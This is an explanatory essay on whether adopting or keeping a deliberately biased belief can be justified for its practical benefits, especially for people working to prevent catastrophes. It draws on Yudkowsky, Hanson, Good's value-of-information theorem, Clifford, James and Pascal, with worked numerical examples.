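# Does the practical value of accurate reasoning ever justify a chosen bias?

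## What does it mean to value accurate reasoning for its results?

Accurate beliefs have instrumental value, which means that people who hold them tend to get more of what they want. A doctor who knows which drug works cures more patients, and a traveller who knows when the train leaves catches it. Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, have long disputed whether accuracy has any value beyond such results. If it does not, a person seems to have a reason to prefer a false belief whenever it would bring better results. This problem is especially hard for people who try to prevent catastrophes, meaning disasters that could kill a large part of humanity or end it. They need to make good decisions more than most people do, and that requires true beliefs. But they also need stamina, allies and money, and true beliefs do not always help with those.

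In a hypothetical case, an epidemiologist is building a system to detect new pandemics early, and the evidence she has suggests about a 10% chance that it will work within the decade. She notices that she would do better work if she thought the chance was 40%, because she would recruit with more conviction and keep going after a bad year. A colleague has the opposite problem. The evidence suggests about a 3% chance of a severe pandemic over the same decade, but he drifts into easier projects unless he thinks the chance is nearer 30%. Both want fewer deaths, and to each of them, holding a belief that the evidence does not support seems like a way to prevent some.

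### The terms

In *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two skills. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that are as accurate as one's evidence and resources allow. His example of a failure is someone who believes a room contains a bookcase that isn't there, walks over to get a book, and is disappointed. Instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's aims, selfish or not. For example, someone might take the early train because the interview matters more to them than the sleep.

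The words about evidence and resources matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that the economist Herbert Simon wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. Someone who reads the two sources she could find on whether Julius Caesar was bald, and then guesses wrongly, has done nothing epistemically irrational.

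A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A shopper might have a credence of 90% that the corner shop has milk. Calibration is how closely credences match how often the claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain.

A bias is a systematic lean of belief away from what the evidence supports. Bensinger's *Biases* uses an urn to show how this differs from random error. The urn holds seventy white balls and thirty red ones, and someone draws ten to estimate the mix. She may draw four reds by luck and guess too high, but that kind of error can go in either direction and tends to shrink as she draws more. If the white balls are heavier and sink, handfuls from the top will consistently contain too many reds, and drawing more handfuls won't correct the error. In another version,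 the bias is in the person. The red balls can treat her brother's disease, and she overestimates their number because she wishes there were more. The epidemiologist's 40% would be an error of this last kind, and her estimate would still be biased if she read twice as many project reports just as hopefully.

A selective bias is one that someone adopts or keeps on purpose in some matters, for its expected benefit, while seeking accuracy in the rest. An amateur runner might keep exact accounts at work but let himself believe, despite his training times, that he will finish the marathon in under four hours, because the belief gets him out to train in the rain. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *… What's a Bias, Again?*, uses "bias" more narrowly, for errors that come from the evolved shape of human mental machinery. It calls errors that come from adopted beliefs "mistakes", which he thinks are much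 easier to correct. In that sense, nobody could adopt a bias. The question of whether to make deliberate exceptions to accuracy needs the wider sense, in which any systematic lean counts as a bias, whatever its origin.

### Why want the truth?

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Why Truth?*, gave three motives for seeking true beliefs, each of which leads people to pursue different questions. A curious person follows her own taste, and may put more effort into a harder puzzle because it is more fun. Someone with a practical goal, such as building an airplane or buying chocolate milk, ranks questions by how much the answers could sway her choice, how much the choice matters, and how likely she is to find an answer that changes it. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and it can be calculated. A person who feels a moral duty to seek truth follows her ideals about which truths are most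 important, and tends to think that other people should seek them too. Yudkowsky also counts as a form of duty the view that everyone is obliged to seek truth because doing so is useful to society.

Philosophers make much the same distinction between wanting to know something because it is useful and wanting to know it out of curiosity. Grimm (2008) contrasts a traveller who wants to know when the flight to Chicago leaves with the “sheer intellectual curiosity” that the philosopher of science Carl Hempel described.

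The epidemiologist's motive would soon affect which questions she studied. If she were curious, she might study the evolutionary history of bat viruses. If she wanted practical results, she would turn to a duller question, perhaps whether hospitals will report odd cases within a week. If she were acting from duty, she might pursue some fact that her profession prefers not to discuss, whether or not it bears on detection.

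Yudkowsky is wary of duty as a motive because people can learn very bad ways of thinking as duties. His example is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who announces that the ship's chance of surviving a black hole is only 2.234%, when the ship survives nine times in ten. Spock gives the figure to four significant digits, but it is too low by a factor of about forty. On Yudkowsky's account, a person who reasons this way out of duty reaches the wrong answer and then protests that he followed the proper form. Curiosity can also fall short as a motive, because it may fade once the mystery has gone, before people have verified the answer. For most of history, campfire tales about gods and heroes were enough to satisfy it.

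Practical use supplies an external check, which both of these lack. If the airplane crashes, or the shop turns out to have no chocolate milk, something was wrong with the thinking, even if the thinker felt they had reasoned properly. Over many such trials, people find out which ways of thinking work. According to Yudkowsky, this set humanity on the path of science.

It is less clear how well results can check reasoning about catastrophes. Engineers can watch a plane fail and build another, but nobody can rerun a global catastrophe to see which precautions worked. If a pandemic never comes, the epidemiologist may never learn whether she prevented it. In a comment under *Something to Protect* (2008), an essay on what drives people to reason well, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected no feedback on his own final success or failure for probably at least ten years. That leaves smaller tests, such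 as whether the hospitals did report within the week. The lack of feedback makes careful reasoning more important, since little else will catch an error in time, but it also means that someone could hold a comfortable bias for decades without suffering for it.

*Something to Protect* makes the strongest claim for the practical motive, that people reason really well only when they have a cause that matters more to them than their pride in being rational. Its example is a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and saving 500 with 90% probability (and none otherwise). Many people take the certain option and feel that this is the responsible choice. But suppose a parent's daughter is among the 500, and nobody knows which one she is. The certain option gives her an 80% chance of survival and the gamble gives her 90%, so the parent is likely to drop the principle about certainty and do the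 arithmetic. One reader of the essay pointed out that if the 500 are the last people alive, a 10% risk of extinction might well outweigh the extra lives. I think the general point holds in such examples only if the person has counted everything she cares about.

<br>

In the same essay, Yudkowsky writes that however much people profess to love usefulness, “you should never actually end up deliberately believing a useful false statement.” The essay's argument does not obviously support this rule, and he doesn't argue for it separately there. One reader, Caledonian, objected that anyone who values something above rationality will discard rationality when the two conflict. Another, Julian Morrison, answered that people with a cause have to conform to the real world, because that is where the cause has to succeed. Morrison's answer explains why the epidemiologist should throw out a method that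 fails, but not why she should refuse a false belief that works.

Someone who values truth only for its usefulness loses nothing by giving up a truth if the results really are better, but someone who values it out of curiosity or duty loses something whatever she gains. In a later revision of *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky called curiosity the most foundational of his motives, so his refusal of useful falsehoods may not rest on usefulness alone.

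### Hanson's warning

In *The Costs of Rationality*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) makes the opposing case to an audience of people trying to become more rational. He uses “rational” in roughly the sense of epistemic rationality given above, which is believing what is true as well as one's limited information and powers of analysis permit. He grants that this often helps people to reach their goals. But he argues that evolution shaped human minds away from truth in many ways, because believing the truth often interfered with what evolution was selecting for. Besides taking time and effort, accuracy can therefore make a person less popular, less loved and less successful, and Hanson thinks these outcomes “pretty likely” in many situations that one can identify in advance. He ends by asking his readers whether they want to be rational on all topics, or would do better to limit it to the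 usual practical ones, where other people respect it.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a mechanism for this. In an interview for Scientific American, *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, he said that self-deception could have evolved because it makes deceiving others easier, and deception succeeds only while nobody detects it. One of Hanson's readers gave the everyday example of a bad liar who doubts the religion of the people around them and may get on best by coming to believe it. *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* summarises Trivers's theory as also allowing for a positive kind of self-deception that orients an organism favourably toward the future, which is close to what the epidemiologist wants.

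Yudkowsky accepts much of this history. He too describes mental machinery that evolved to win political arguments, or to believe what others believe in order to get along. He and Hanson disagree about what a person should do about it, and Hanson's argument has a gap concerning catastrophes. A bias that helped someone's ancestors win allies and raise children may not necessarily help anyone stop a pandemic. Hanson says accuracy may be the wrong approach to love, respect, beauty, inspiration, meaning, satisfaction and success “as commonly understood”. Preventing a catastrophe is a different sort of goal, though the people who pursue it still need some of the things on his list.

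Another of Hanson's observations counts more directly against them. Hanson (2009), in *Enhancing Our Truth Orientation*, compares beliefs to clothes. People dress for warmth in harsh weather and for appearance in mild weather. Likewise, they may want accuracy when the stakes are high and care mainly about their image when a belief has few direct personal consequences. Beliefs about catastrophes have enormous stakes for the world but often only slight direct consequences for the person who holds them, since one person's opinion about pandemics rarely changes whether she catches anything. If Hanson is right, people may hold these beliefs for show, and the size of the danger will not by itself make anyone reason carefully.

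Examples of useful false belief also deserve closer scrutiny than they usually get. A commenter on *Why Truth?* was puzzled by a job applicant who does better in an interview because he overrates his chances. Someone replied that the interviewer sees only his confident manner, so we should ask whether he could get that manner in some other way, and with what drawbacks. The epidemiologist could ask the same about her estimate of 40%. She needs energy and persistence, and a good team or a long holiday might supply them with her estimate at 10%. Sometimes the example will stand, because there is no substitute or because every substitute has worse drawbacks than self-deception.

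The exchange raises two questions. The first is whether the aim of preventing catastrophe gives a person a reason to stay unbiased. The second is whether that aim permits exceptions where a bias would serve it better. Yudkowsky's airplane example supports answering yes to the first, and Hanson doesn't deny that accuracy is often useful. But this leaves the second question open. A general reason for accuracy could have exceptions, just as a person can have a general reason to tell their doctor the truth even if a lie would help on one occasion.

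### Adopting, keeping and not correcting

People who talk about "allowing" a bias may mean different things. Adopting a bias means deliberately moving from an accurate belief to a skewed one. For example, the epidemiologist believes 10%, knows that the evidence supports it, and tries to reach 40% by reading only about projects that succeeded. Keeping a bias means already having one, suspecting that you do, and refusing a correction because the bias seems useful. Suppose the epidemiologist instead reached 40% through ordinary optimism, and when a colleague offers to show her over lunch how often similar projects have failed, she makes an excuse not to go.

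Not bothering to correct a bias has a different motive. She probably also overrates her department's past record. She would like an accurate view of it, but getting one would take a month in the archives, and that month is better spent on the detection system. If someone gave her the correction, she would take it, but she would still refuse to have the 40% corrected. Only adopting or keeping a bias counts as selective bias, because only in those cases does she want the false belief for its effects.

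Adopting a bias is harder than keeping one, because she has to believe against evidence she has already weighed, and it is doubtful that people can do that at will. To keep a bias, she only has to avoid a lunch. But then she doesn't know how far off she is, so she can't tell what she loses by being biased. One of Hanson's commenters made the general point that irrational people don't know what they lose by being irrational.

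Hanson's later essay *Don't Be “Rationalist”* is largely a case for leaving biases uncorrected. He thinks almost nobody can see every topic honestly, because the forces that bias people are often stronger than their will to resist. He concludes that people should use their limited capacity for rationality where truth matters most to them. For example, someone who helps the world mainly through plumbing should try to be honest about plumbing and not claim to be honest about everything.

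In *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued against being vigilant only about important topics, because he considered accuracy a habit. While awake, lucid dreamers practise asking whether they are dreaming, because dreams suppress the thought that would prompt the question. Alexander argued that irrationality likewise suppresses the thought that one might be irrational, so someone who saves her vigilance for important topics may fail to use it when one comes up. The analogy is suggestive, but his only other evidence that habits of accuracy carry over between subjects is his own experience.

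A commenter called Liza distinguished between noticing that a statistic is suspiciously welcome, which can become a habit, and tracing it to its source and checking the method, which takes hours that have to be rationed. This distinction probably removes much of the disagreement. Another commenter, Tristan, added that people who lack time to investigate still aren't entitled to believe what they like, since they can admit that they know little about the matter. So the epidemiologist can skip searching the archives, as long as she treats her department's record as unchecked and puts little weight on it when she plans.

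## How much is an accurate belief worth when a catastrophe is at stake?

The epidemiologist left her department's archives alone because she judged that the answer wasn't worth a month of searching. To calculate such things, decision theorists start from expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. "Utility" here means only how much the person wants an outcome, for whatever reason. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A photographer has to decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. Suppose a fine day there is worth 100 to him, a wasted trip is worth −40, and staying at home is worth 0. If he gives fine weather a 30% chance, the expected utility of going is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2,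 so going is slightly better than staying at home.

### What a piece of information is worth

Now suppose a government can pay 10 (say, in millions of dollars) for a precaution that would prevent a loss of 1,000. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 10/1,000, or 1%. This is the decision threshold. The government's experts think the probability is either 3% or 0.1%, and consider the two equally likely.

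If the officials have to decide now, they can only average the two figures, which gives 1.55%. That is above the threshold, so they should pay. But if a study first showed them which figure is right, they could pay only when the hazard is 3%. The table lists the expected costs, each already multiplied by the one-half chance that its column applies.

| | Hazard is 3% | Hazard is 0.1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
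| Pay for the precaution | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 15 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

Without the study, the officials have to pick one row, and the cheaper row costs 10. With the study, they can pick the cheaper entry in each column, at an expected cost of 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. The study is therefore worth 4.5 to them, and they should commission it at any price below that.

The general formula needs a little notation. Call the available acts Aⱼ, the ways the world might be Hᵢ, and the possible results of the study Eₖ. The utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true is uᵢⱼ. P(Hᵢ) is the agent's present credence in Hᵢ, and P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) is her credence in it after she sees result Eₖ. Then:

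Value of information = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ [Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ] − maxⱼ [Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ]

The part before the minus sign is the value she expects if she sees the result and then picks the best act for it. The part after it is the value she expects from the act that is best given her present credences. A study is therefore worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same choice. Otherwise its value depends on the considerations that *Why Truth?* uses to rank practical questions, which the formula quantifies.

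### Why free evidence does not hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Someone who knows only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse can work out a probability that the horse will win, and someone who also knows much more about the race can work out another. Both probabilities are correct relative to the evidence used, but almost anyone would rather bet using the better-informed one. Ayer argued that a leading theory of probability could not explain why. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered him with a proof that the value of free information is never negative. Torsell sets out the proof in four steps.

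1. Multiply P(Eₖ) into the sum beside it in the formula. Each term then contains the probability that Hᵢ is true and the study also comes out as Eₖ. Write f(j,k) for the part of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. In the officials' table, these parts are the four entries in the middle (as costs, so the smallest is best).
2. An agent who decides without looking has to take the same act whatever the result would have been. The most she can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k), the best row total.
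3. An agent who looks first can take a different act for each result. She can expect Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k), the sum of the best entries in each column.
4. The sum of the best entries is at least as good as the best row total, because an agent who looks is still free to take the same act every time. It is strictly better unless some one act would be best whatever the result.

Others saw this before Good. Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage had a proof in 1954. In 1986, the philosopher Brian Skyrms found another in Frank Ramsey's unpublished papers at Cambridge.

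*Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2018) gives a different proof for animals, with reproductive success in place of utility. The proof relies on the fact that, if an agent updates correctly, the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, equals her current credence. For example, if she is equally likely to end up at 3% or 0.1%, her credence now is 1.55%. So an animal that looked and then ignored what it saw would do as well on average as one that never looked, and an animal that makes the best use of what it sees would do at least as well. Field and Bonsall then assume that looking itself lowers reproductive success. If only one action could save the animal, or if it currently lives where only one cue ever appears, it gains nothing from looking and reproduces less successfully than if it hadn't looked.

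Ayer had asked about evidence people already have, while Good's proof is about collecting more. Good replied that a person can treat her existing evidence as a record, and that consulting it is an observation that takes almost no effort. His reply applies to the lunch the epidemiologist avoided, where a colleague would have shown her how often similar projects fail. Leaving aside the hour it takes, she should expect, by her current credences, to choose at least as well after the lunch as before it. Any good reason to stay away must be something other than making better choices.

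The proof has conditions, most of which London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, collect:

- The information is free, in money, time and anything else the agent minds losing.
- She updates correctly, so that her new credence in a claim equals her old credence in it given the result. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the proof to agents who learn something without becoming certain of it.
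- She will go on to choose the act that is best by her new credences and her present aims.
- Neither looking nor acting changes the probabilities of the states that matter, and nobody else changes their behaviour because she has looked.
- She has a single probability for each claim. An agent who can only name a range of probabilities may do better to ignore some information, as Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue.
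- If there are infinitely many possibilities, her probabilities for them still add up to one in the ordinary way.

Each of these can fail, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, calls the conclusion as people usually state it “clearly false”. Even when they all hold, the guarantee is only about what the agent expects given her own credences, so a true report can still mislead her.

Much the same reasoning counts against a chosen bias. If the epidemiologist skews her credences, she will either choose the act that her accurate credences favour or choose one that she would have expected to be no better, and usually worse. So a bias can't help her choose between acts. But she wanted the 40% because she hoped it would make her work harder and recruit better. Those effects don't come from choosing well between options, and Good's formula has no term for them.

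### What a bias costs

The officials' example can also show how much loss a bias causes. Suppose the official in charge is an optimist who halves every probability. The average risk is 1.55%, but he takes it to be 0.775%. Because that is below the threshold, he does nothing. The true expected loss is then 15.5, whereas an accurate official would have spent 10, so his optimism adds 5.5 to the expected loss.

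Now suppose he has the study. If he learns that the hazard is 3%, he halves that too, but 1.5% is still above the threshold, so he pays. If he learns that it is 0.1%, he treats it as 0.05% and rightly does nothing. The bias does no harm here because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold his estimate falls, and he makes the same choices as an accurate official. A stronger bias would still do harm. If he divided every probability by four, he would take the 3% hazard for 0.75% and do nothing even after reading the study, at an expected loss of 30 instead of 10.

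The optimist who underestimates the risk by half would also undervalue the study. By his figures, the expected loss is 7.75 if he does nothing and 5.25 if he has the study, so he would pay at most 2.5 for it. It would actually save him 10, by cutting his true expected loss from 15.5 to 5.5. At a price of 3, an accurate official would buy the study and the optimist would refuse it, although he needs it more. If someone keeps a bias in the hope that evidence will correct it in time, the bias may affect how much evidence they look for.

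This optimist at least treats good and bad news alike. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a worse habit, motivated scepticism, which means checking unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. He cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. Two people with this habit can read the same material and end up disagreeing more, and someone who knows more ways to find fault with an argument may change her mind more slowly.

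Yudkowsky supports this with experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Students who read an apparently balanced set ended up with more extreme versions of their initial views, and the politically knowledgeable were more prone to these biases. More evidence is not a safe remedy for such readers, because they don't meet Good's condition that the agent updates correctly.

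### Do larger stakes make accuracy worth more?

Yudkowsky writes that doubling the stakes doubles the value of information about them, and he thinks the value of clear thinking grows in much the same way. This is right if the cost of the precaution doubles along with the loss. Raising the cost to 20 and the loss to 2,000 would raise the value of the officials' study from 4.5 to 9. But catastrophes differ from ordinary accidents mainly in the size of the loss, and the cost of a precaution need not rise with it. If the precaution still costs 10 and only the loss grows, the value of the study rises at first and then falls to zero.

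| Loss prevented | Decision threshold | Best choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | Do nothing | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | Pay | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | Pay | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Pay | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | Pay | 0 |

When the loss is 1,000,000, the precaution is worth buying in both cases. Even at a 0.1% risk, the expected loss is 1,000, a hundred times the price. The officials should buy it without waiting for the study, and the optimist will buy it too. Without the study, he would skip it only if he underestimated the average risk by a factor of more than 1,550. So if a precaution is cheap and reliable and the possible loss is enormous, greater accuracy about the hazard may not affect whether to buy it.

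The threshold is now one in 100,000, and people are bad at judging probabilities that small. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 81% of the time when they gave odds of a thousand to one, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. These were quiz questions, so the error rates don't apply directly to forecasts of rare disasters. Still, if an expert tells an official that a hazard has a one in a million probability, without good data or a tested model to support the figure, the official can't be confident that the probability is below the threshold. If it were one in a thousand, skipping the precaution would save 10 and lose 1,000 on average.

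People don't get better at answering a question just because it is important. According to Yudkowsky, experimenters commonly find that offering people money doesn't remove a bias, even in a study in China that offered the equivalent of three months' salary. The participants weren't making mistakes on purpose, so they could want to do better without knowing how. Training helps somewhat. In an experiment by the decision theorists Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside the range 34% of the time before training and 19% afterwards, compared with the 2% that their stated confidence implied.

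### When hazards compete for one budget

Governments usually face several hazards and have limited money to guard against them. Suppose two hazards have probabilities of 3% and 2%, and each would cause a loss of 1,000,000. A precaution against either costs 10, and there is money for only one. An official who halves both probabilities gets 1.5% and 1%, and still covers the 3% hazard. An official who halves only the 3% gets 1.5% against 2% and covers the wrong one. Her mistake raises the remaining expected loss from 20,000 to 30,000. If each hazard had its own budget, she would have covered both, and the same error would have cost nothing. A selective bias can therefore do great harm to priorities that a uniform bias, which shifts every estimate in the same proportion, would leave unchanged.

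This works only if the bias is the same for everything that competes for the money. A finance ministry that underestimates the probability of every global catastrophe by half, and estimates road deaths accurately, will rank the catastrophes correctly against each other but may spend too little on all of them compared with road safety.

People overestimate some dangers and underestimate others without choosing to. In a study that Yudkowsky reports, people thought that accidents kill as many people as disease, though disease kills about 16 times as many. They also thought that homicide kills more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated closely with how selectively two newspapers had reported deaths. This unintended bias can distort a budget in the same way as a chosen one.

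People also misjudge the size of losses. When researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. An official who treated all large losses as equal would rank hazards by probability alone, putting a 3% chance of ten thousand deaths (300 expected deaths) ahead of a 2% chance of ten million (200,000 expected deaths).

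Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the value of information to this kind of choice ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk). The usual calculation requires a money value for preventing a catastrophe, and Barrett found published estimates ranging from $10 billion to infinity. He therefore compared precautions by how much each lowers the yearly probability of a global catastrophe per dollar. He then worked out how much a funder could add to the bill for research before the best precaution chosen with its help became no better value than the best one chosen without it. His formula for this is

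Value of research = E[c_b × (r_a / r_b) − c_a]

where E means the expected value, c is the cost of a precaution and r is the reduction in probability that it brings. The letter b marks the precaution that looks best before the research, and a the one that looks best after it.

His illustration has three hazards: asteroids that telescopes can easily see, dark comets that they can't, and nuclear war. Tracking asteroids and deflecting any on course to hit the Earth costs $7.5 billion and helps only against the first hazard. Storing a year's food for all of humanity costs $1.8 trillion and might help after any of the three disasters. If the calculation includes nuclear war, food storage lowers the risk about 2.5 times as much per dollar as asteroid tracking. If it doesn't, tracking is about 20 times as cost-effective as food storage. Research that removed all uncertainty would be worth $2 billion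 with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

The dollar amounts shouldn't carry much weight, because Barrett chose simple inputs to show the method and real research never removes all uncertainty. His derivation also treats the average of a ratio as equal to the ratio of the averages, though the two can differ. Unlike Good's measure, his can give research a positive value even when it would not change which precaution is best.

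The reversal is more instructive, because leaving out nuclear war affects the ranking in the same way as giving it a probability of zero. A much milder bias would also put tracking ahead of food. On the model's rounded figures, it would be enough to divide the risk of nuclear war by three while estimating the asteroid and comet risks accurately. Dividing all the risks by three would keep the right order.

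The epidemiologist's 40% is a selective bias of this kind. Suppose a foundation asks her whether to fund her detection system or a rival project to improve the air in hospitals. The two would cost the same and, if they worked, save the same number of lives. The evidence gives her system a 10% chance and the rival 20%. If she believes 40% for her own and is accurate about the other, she will recommend her own and halve the number of lives the foundation can expect to save. If she overestimated both chances by the same factor, she would recommend the rival, but she would also give it an 80% chance and might well leave to join it.

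## Is the benefit of a belief a reason to hold it?

Believing the 40% figure would make the epidemiologist a worse adviser to the foundation, but it might make her a better recruiter, and the good she does by recruiting might outweigh the harm she does by advising. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether a benefit like this is a reason to hold a belief.

### Clifford's shipowner

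In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old, badly built ship to sea full of emigrants. He has begun to doubt it is seaworthy, and he thinks he should perhaps pay for an overhaul. Instead he tells himself that the ship has come home safely many times, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that suspecting the builders would be ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

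Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The man's sincerity is no excuse, because he reached his belief by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely, and says that the owner is just as guilty, but nobody has found him out. He had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had, and its safe arrival doesn't change that evidence. In the same way, a driver who shuts his eyes for ten seconds on a motorway has driven badly even if he hits nothing.

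One might reply that the owner was at fault for letting the ship sail, not for his belief, since he could have believed she was safe and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that he had a duty to inspect her, but argues that nobody who already holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, can investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. The experiments on motivated scepticism support this claim, at least for political beliefs.

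Clifford writes that belief is “ours not for ourselves but for humanity,” and concludes that it is wrong “always, everywhere, and for anyone” to believe something on insufficient evidence. He includes trivial beliefs because each unsupported belief makes the next easier to accept, and because people who believe whatever comforts them teach their friends to be careless about telling them the truth.

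Much of Clifford's argument is about consequences. If unsupported beliefs are wrong because they harm humanity, then an unsupported belief that protected humanity might be permissible. Clifford rules this out by adding that a bad action stays bad whatever follows from it, and that people should not do evil so that good may come. But someone who values accuracy only for its results has no obvious reason to accept that addition.

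The shipowner is also a poor test of whether benefits can justify a belief. His belief saved him money and put other people's lives at risk, so anyone who judges beliefs by their results would condemn him too. A better test would be a belief that helps everyone it affects. Suppose the ship is already in a storm, and the crew will pump harder if the captain sincerely believes the ship will survive.

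### James's reply

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), argued that Clifford's rule is too strict. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, and he defends believing without sufficient evidence only when the option meets three conditions:

- It is live, meaning that both hypotheses seem like real possibilities to the person choosing. James expected his audience to feel some pull towards both Christianity and agnosticism, but none towards theosophy.
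- It is forced, meaning that there is no third course. Someone choosing whether to go out with an umbrella or without one can stay at home, but someone told to accept a truth or go without it has to do one or the other.
- It is momentous, meaning that the stakes are high and the chance may not come again. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

The evidence must also be unable to settle the matter. James says that in that case our feelings not only may decide but must, because leaving the question open is itself a decision made from feeling and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

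James's argument relies on a conflict between the aims of knowing the truth and avoiding error. A person who believes nothing makes no errors but also misses every truth. James thinks Clifford cares too much about error, and compares him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. No one can determine from evidence about the world how much error to risk for the sake of truth.

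James permits less than his title suggests, and the epidemiologist's case doesn't qualify. Her evidence settles what she should believe, which is that the system has about a 10% chance of working. She also isn't forced to choose between believing that it will work and giving it up, because she can start building it while giving it a 10% chance. Clifford allows for this, saying that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, because acting is how they get more evidence.

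James would probably describe the epidemiologist differently, because he measures belief by willingness to act. When a chemist spends a year testing a hypothesis, James says that "he believes in it to that extent." By this measure, if she gives ten years to a project with a 10% chance of success, she already has a good deal of faith in it. So he and Clifford disagree partly about what to call belief. The rest of their disagreement concerns cases in which faith helps to create the fact. For example, a trainful of passengers could overpower a few robbers if each expected the others to join in. Such self-fulfilling beliefs raise their own problems, because the evidence for them depends partly on whether people hold them.

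### Pascal's wager

James also discusses a more purely practical argument, from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. In James's free translation, Pascal says that reason can't tell us whether God exists, so we should look at what we stand to win or lose. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness. If not, they lose at most something finite. Let p be the probability that God exists and c the cost of a religious life. The expected utility of believing is then

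p × ∞ − c = ∞

for any p above zero, while the expected utility of not believing is finite (leaving aside any punishment). The evidence could get a thousand times worse without changing the result.

James thought the argument useless by itself. The Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, could write to James's audience promising infinite happiness to those who accept him, and the same calculation would favor accepting him. They would ignore the letter because the hypothesis is dead for them. He added that if he were God, he might take particular pleasure in refusing the reward to people who believed for such a reason.

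In Pascal's wager, God rewards people for believing, so they have to change their beliefs to win. Arguments about catastrophes can also multiply a small probability by an enormous stake, but people can take precautions without changing their beliefs. A stockpile of vaccine works just as well if the minister who paid for it thought a pandemic unlikely. Likewise, the officials with the cheap precaution had good reason to pay for it without believing the risk was any higher than the evidence suggested.

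Planners can also suppose something without believing it. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, imagines an unlikely event that would be disastrous for anyone unprepared. People might decide to plan on the supposition that it will happen, and he thinks whether that is rational depends on the expected consequences of supposing it. The epidemiologist's colleague could suppose that a severe pandemic is coming when he writes a hospital plan, and still put the chance at 3%. This would improve his plan, though it might not stop him from habitually drifting into easier projects.

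### Can a belief rest on its benefits?

Evidentialism is the view that only evidence can be a reason for belief. *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* defines it more strictly, as the view that people should believe each claim exactly as strongly as the evidence supports it. Pragmatism about belief is the view that the benefits of holding a belief can also be reasons to hold it. Philosophers often cite James as an early pragmatist in this sense, though he lets feeling decide only where the evidence can't.

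Examples involving bribes seem to support evidentialism. Kelly borrows one from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which someone offers him a large sum if he believes that the lights in his office are on. If he knows they are off, the offer won't convince him otherwise. But the money does give him a reason to walk to his office and turn them on, and seeing them on then gives him a reason to believe it.

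People can influence their beliefs indirectly. When Pascal's imagined listener complains that he is unable to believe, Pascal tells him to take holy water and have masses said until belief comes. So a lack of control doesn't seem to explain why we don't call people irrational for lacking a useful belief, as it explains why we don't call them irrational for being short. Kelly agrees that people have this influence, and he doesn't think it matters that it is indirect. A parent may need years of saving and help with homework to get a child into a good university, but the child's benefit is still the parent's reason for doing it.

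Kelly's own argument is about what a belief is based on. Suppose a man has strong evidence that today will go badly, but believes it only because he is gloomy by temperament. The evidence doesn't make his belief rational, because he doesn't base his belief on it. Kelly identifies what a belief is based on by asking what would make the person give it up.

Kelly applies this test to an agnostic who becomes convinced by Pascal's wager, surrounds herself with believers, practises their rituals and eventually believes in God. Then a despot seizes power and starts persecuting the religious. She knows that believing now does her more harm than good, but she will typically go on believing. If the despot had come to power earlier, while she was still trying to believe, she would have stopped trying. The expected benefit was therefore her reason for practising the rituals, but never for believing.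 He concludes that benefits can't make a belief rational, because beliefs can't be based on them.

Wishful thinking is not a counterexample, since a wishful thinker believes something because it would be good if it were true, while Pascal's convert set out to believe for the benefit of having the belief. If the epidemiologist overestimated her system's chances only because she longed for it to work, her longing would explain the error but would not be a reason for it.

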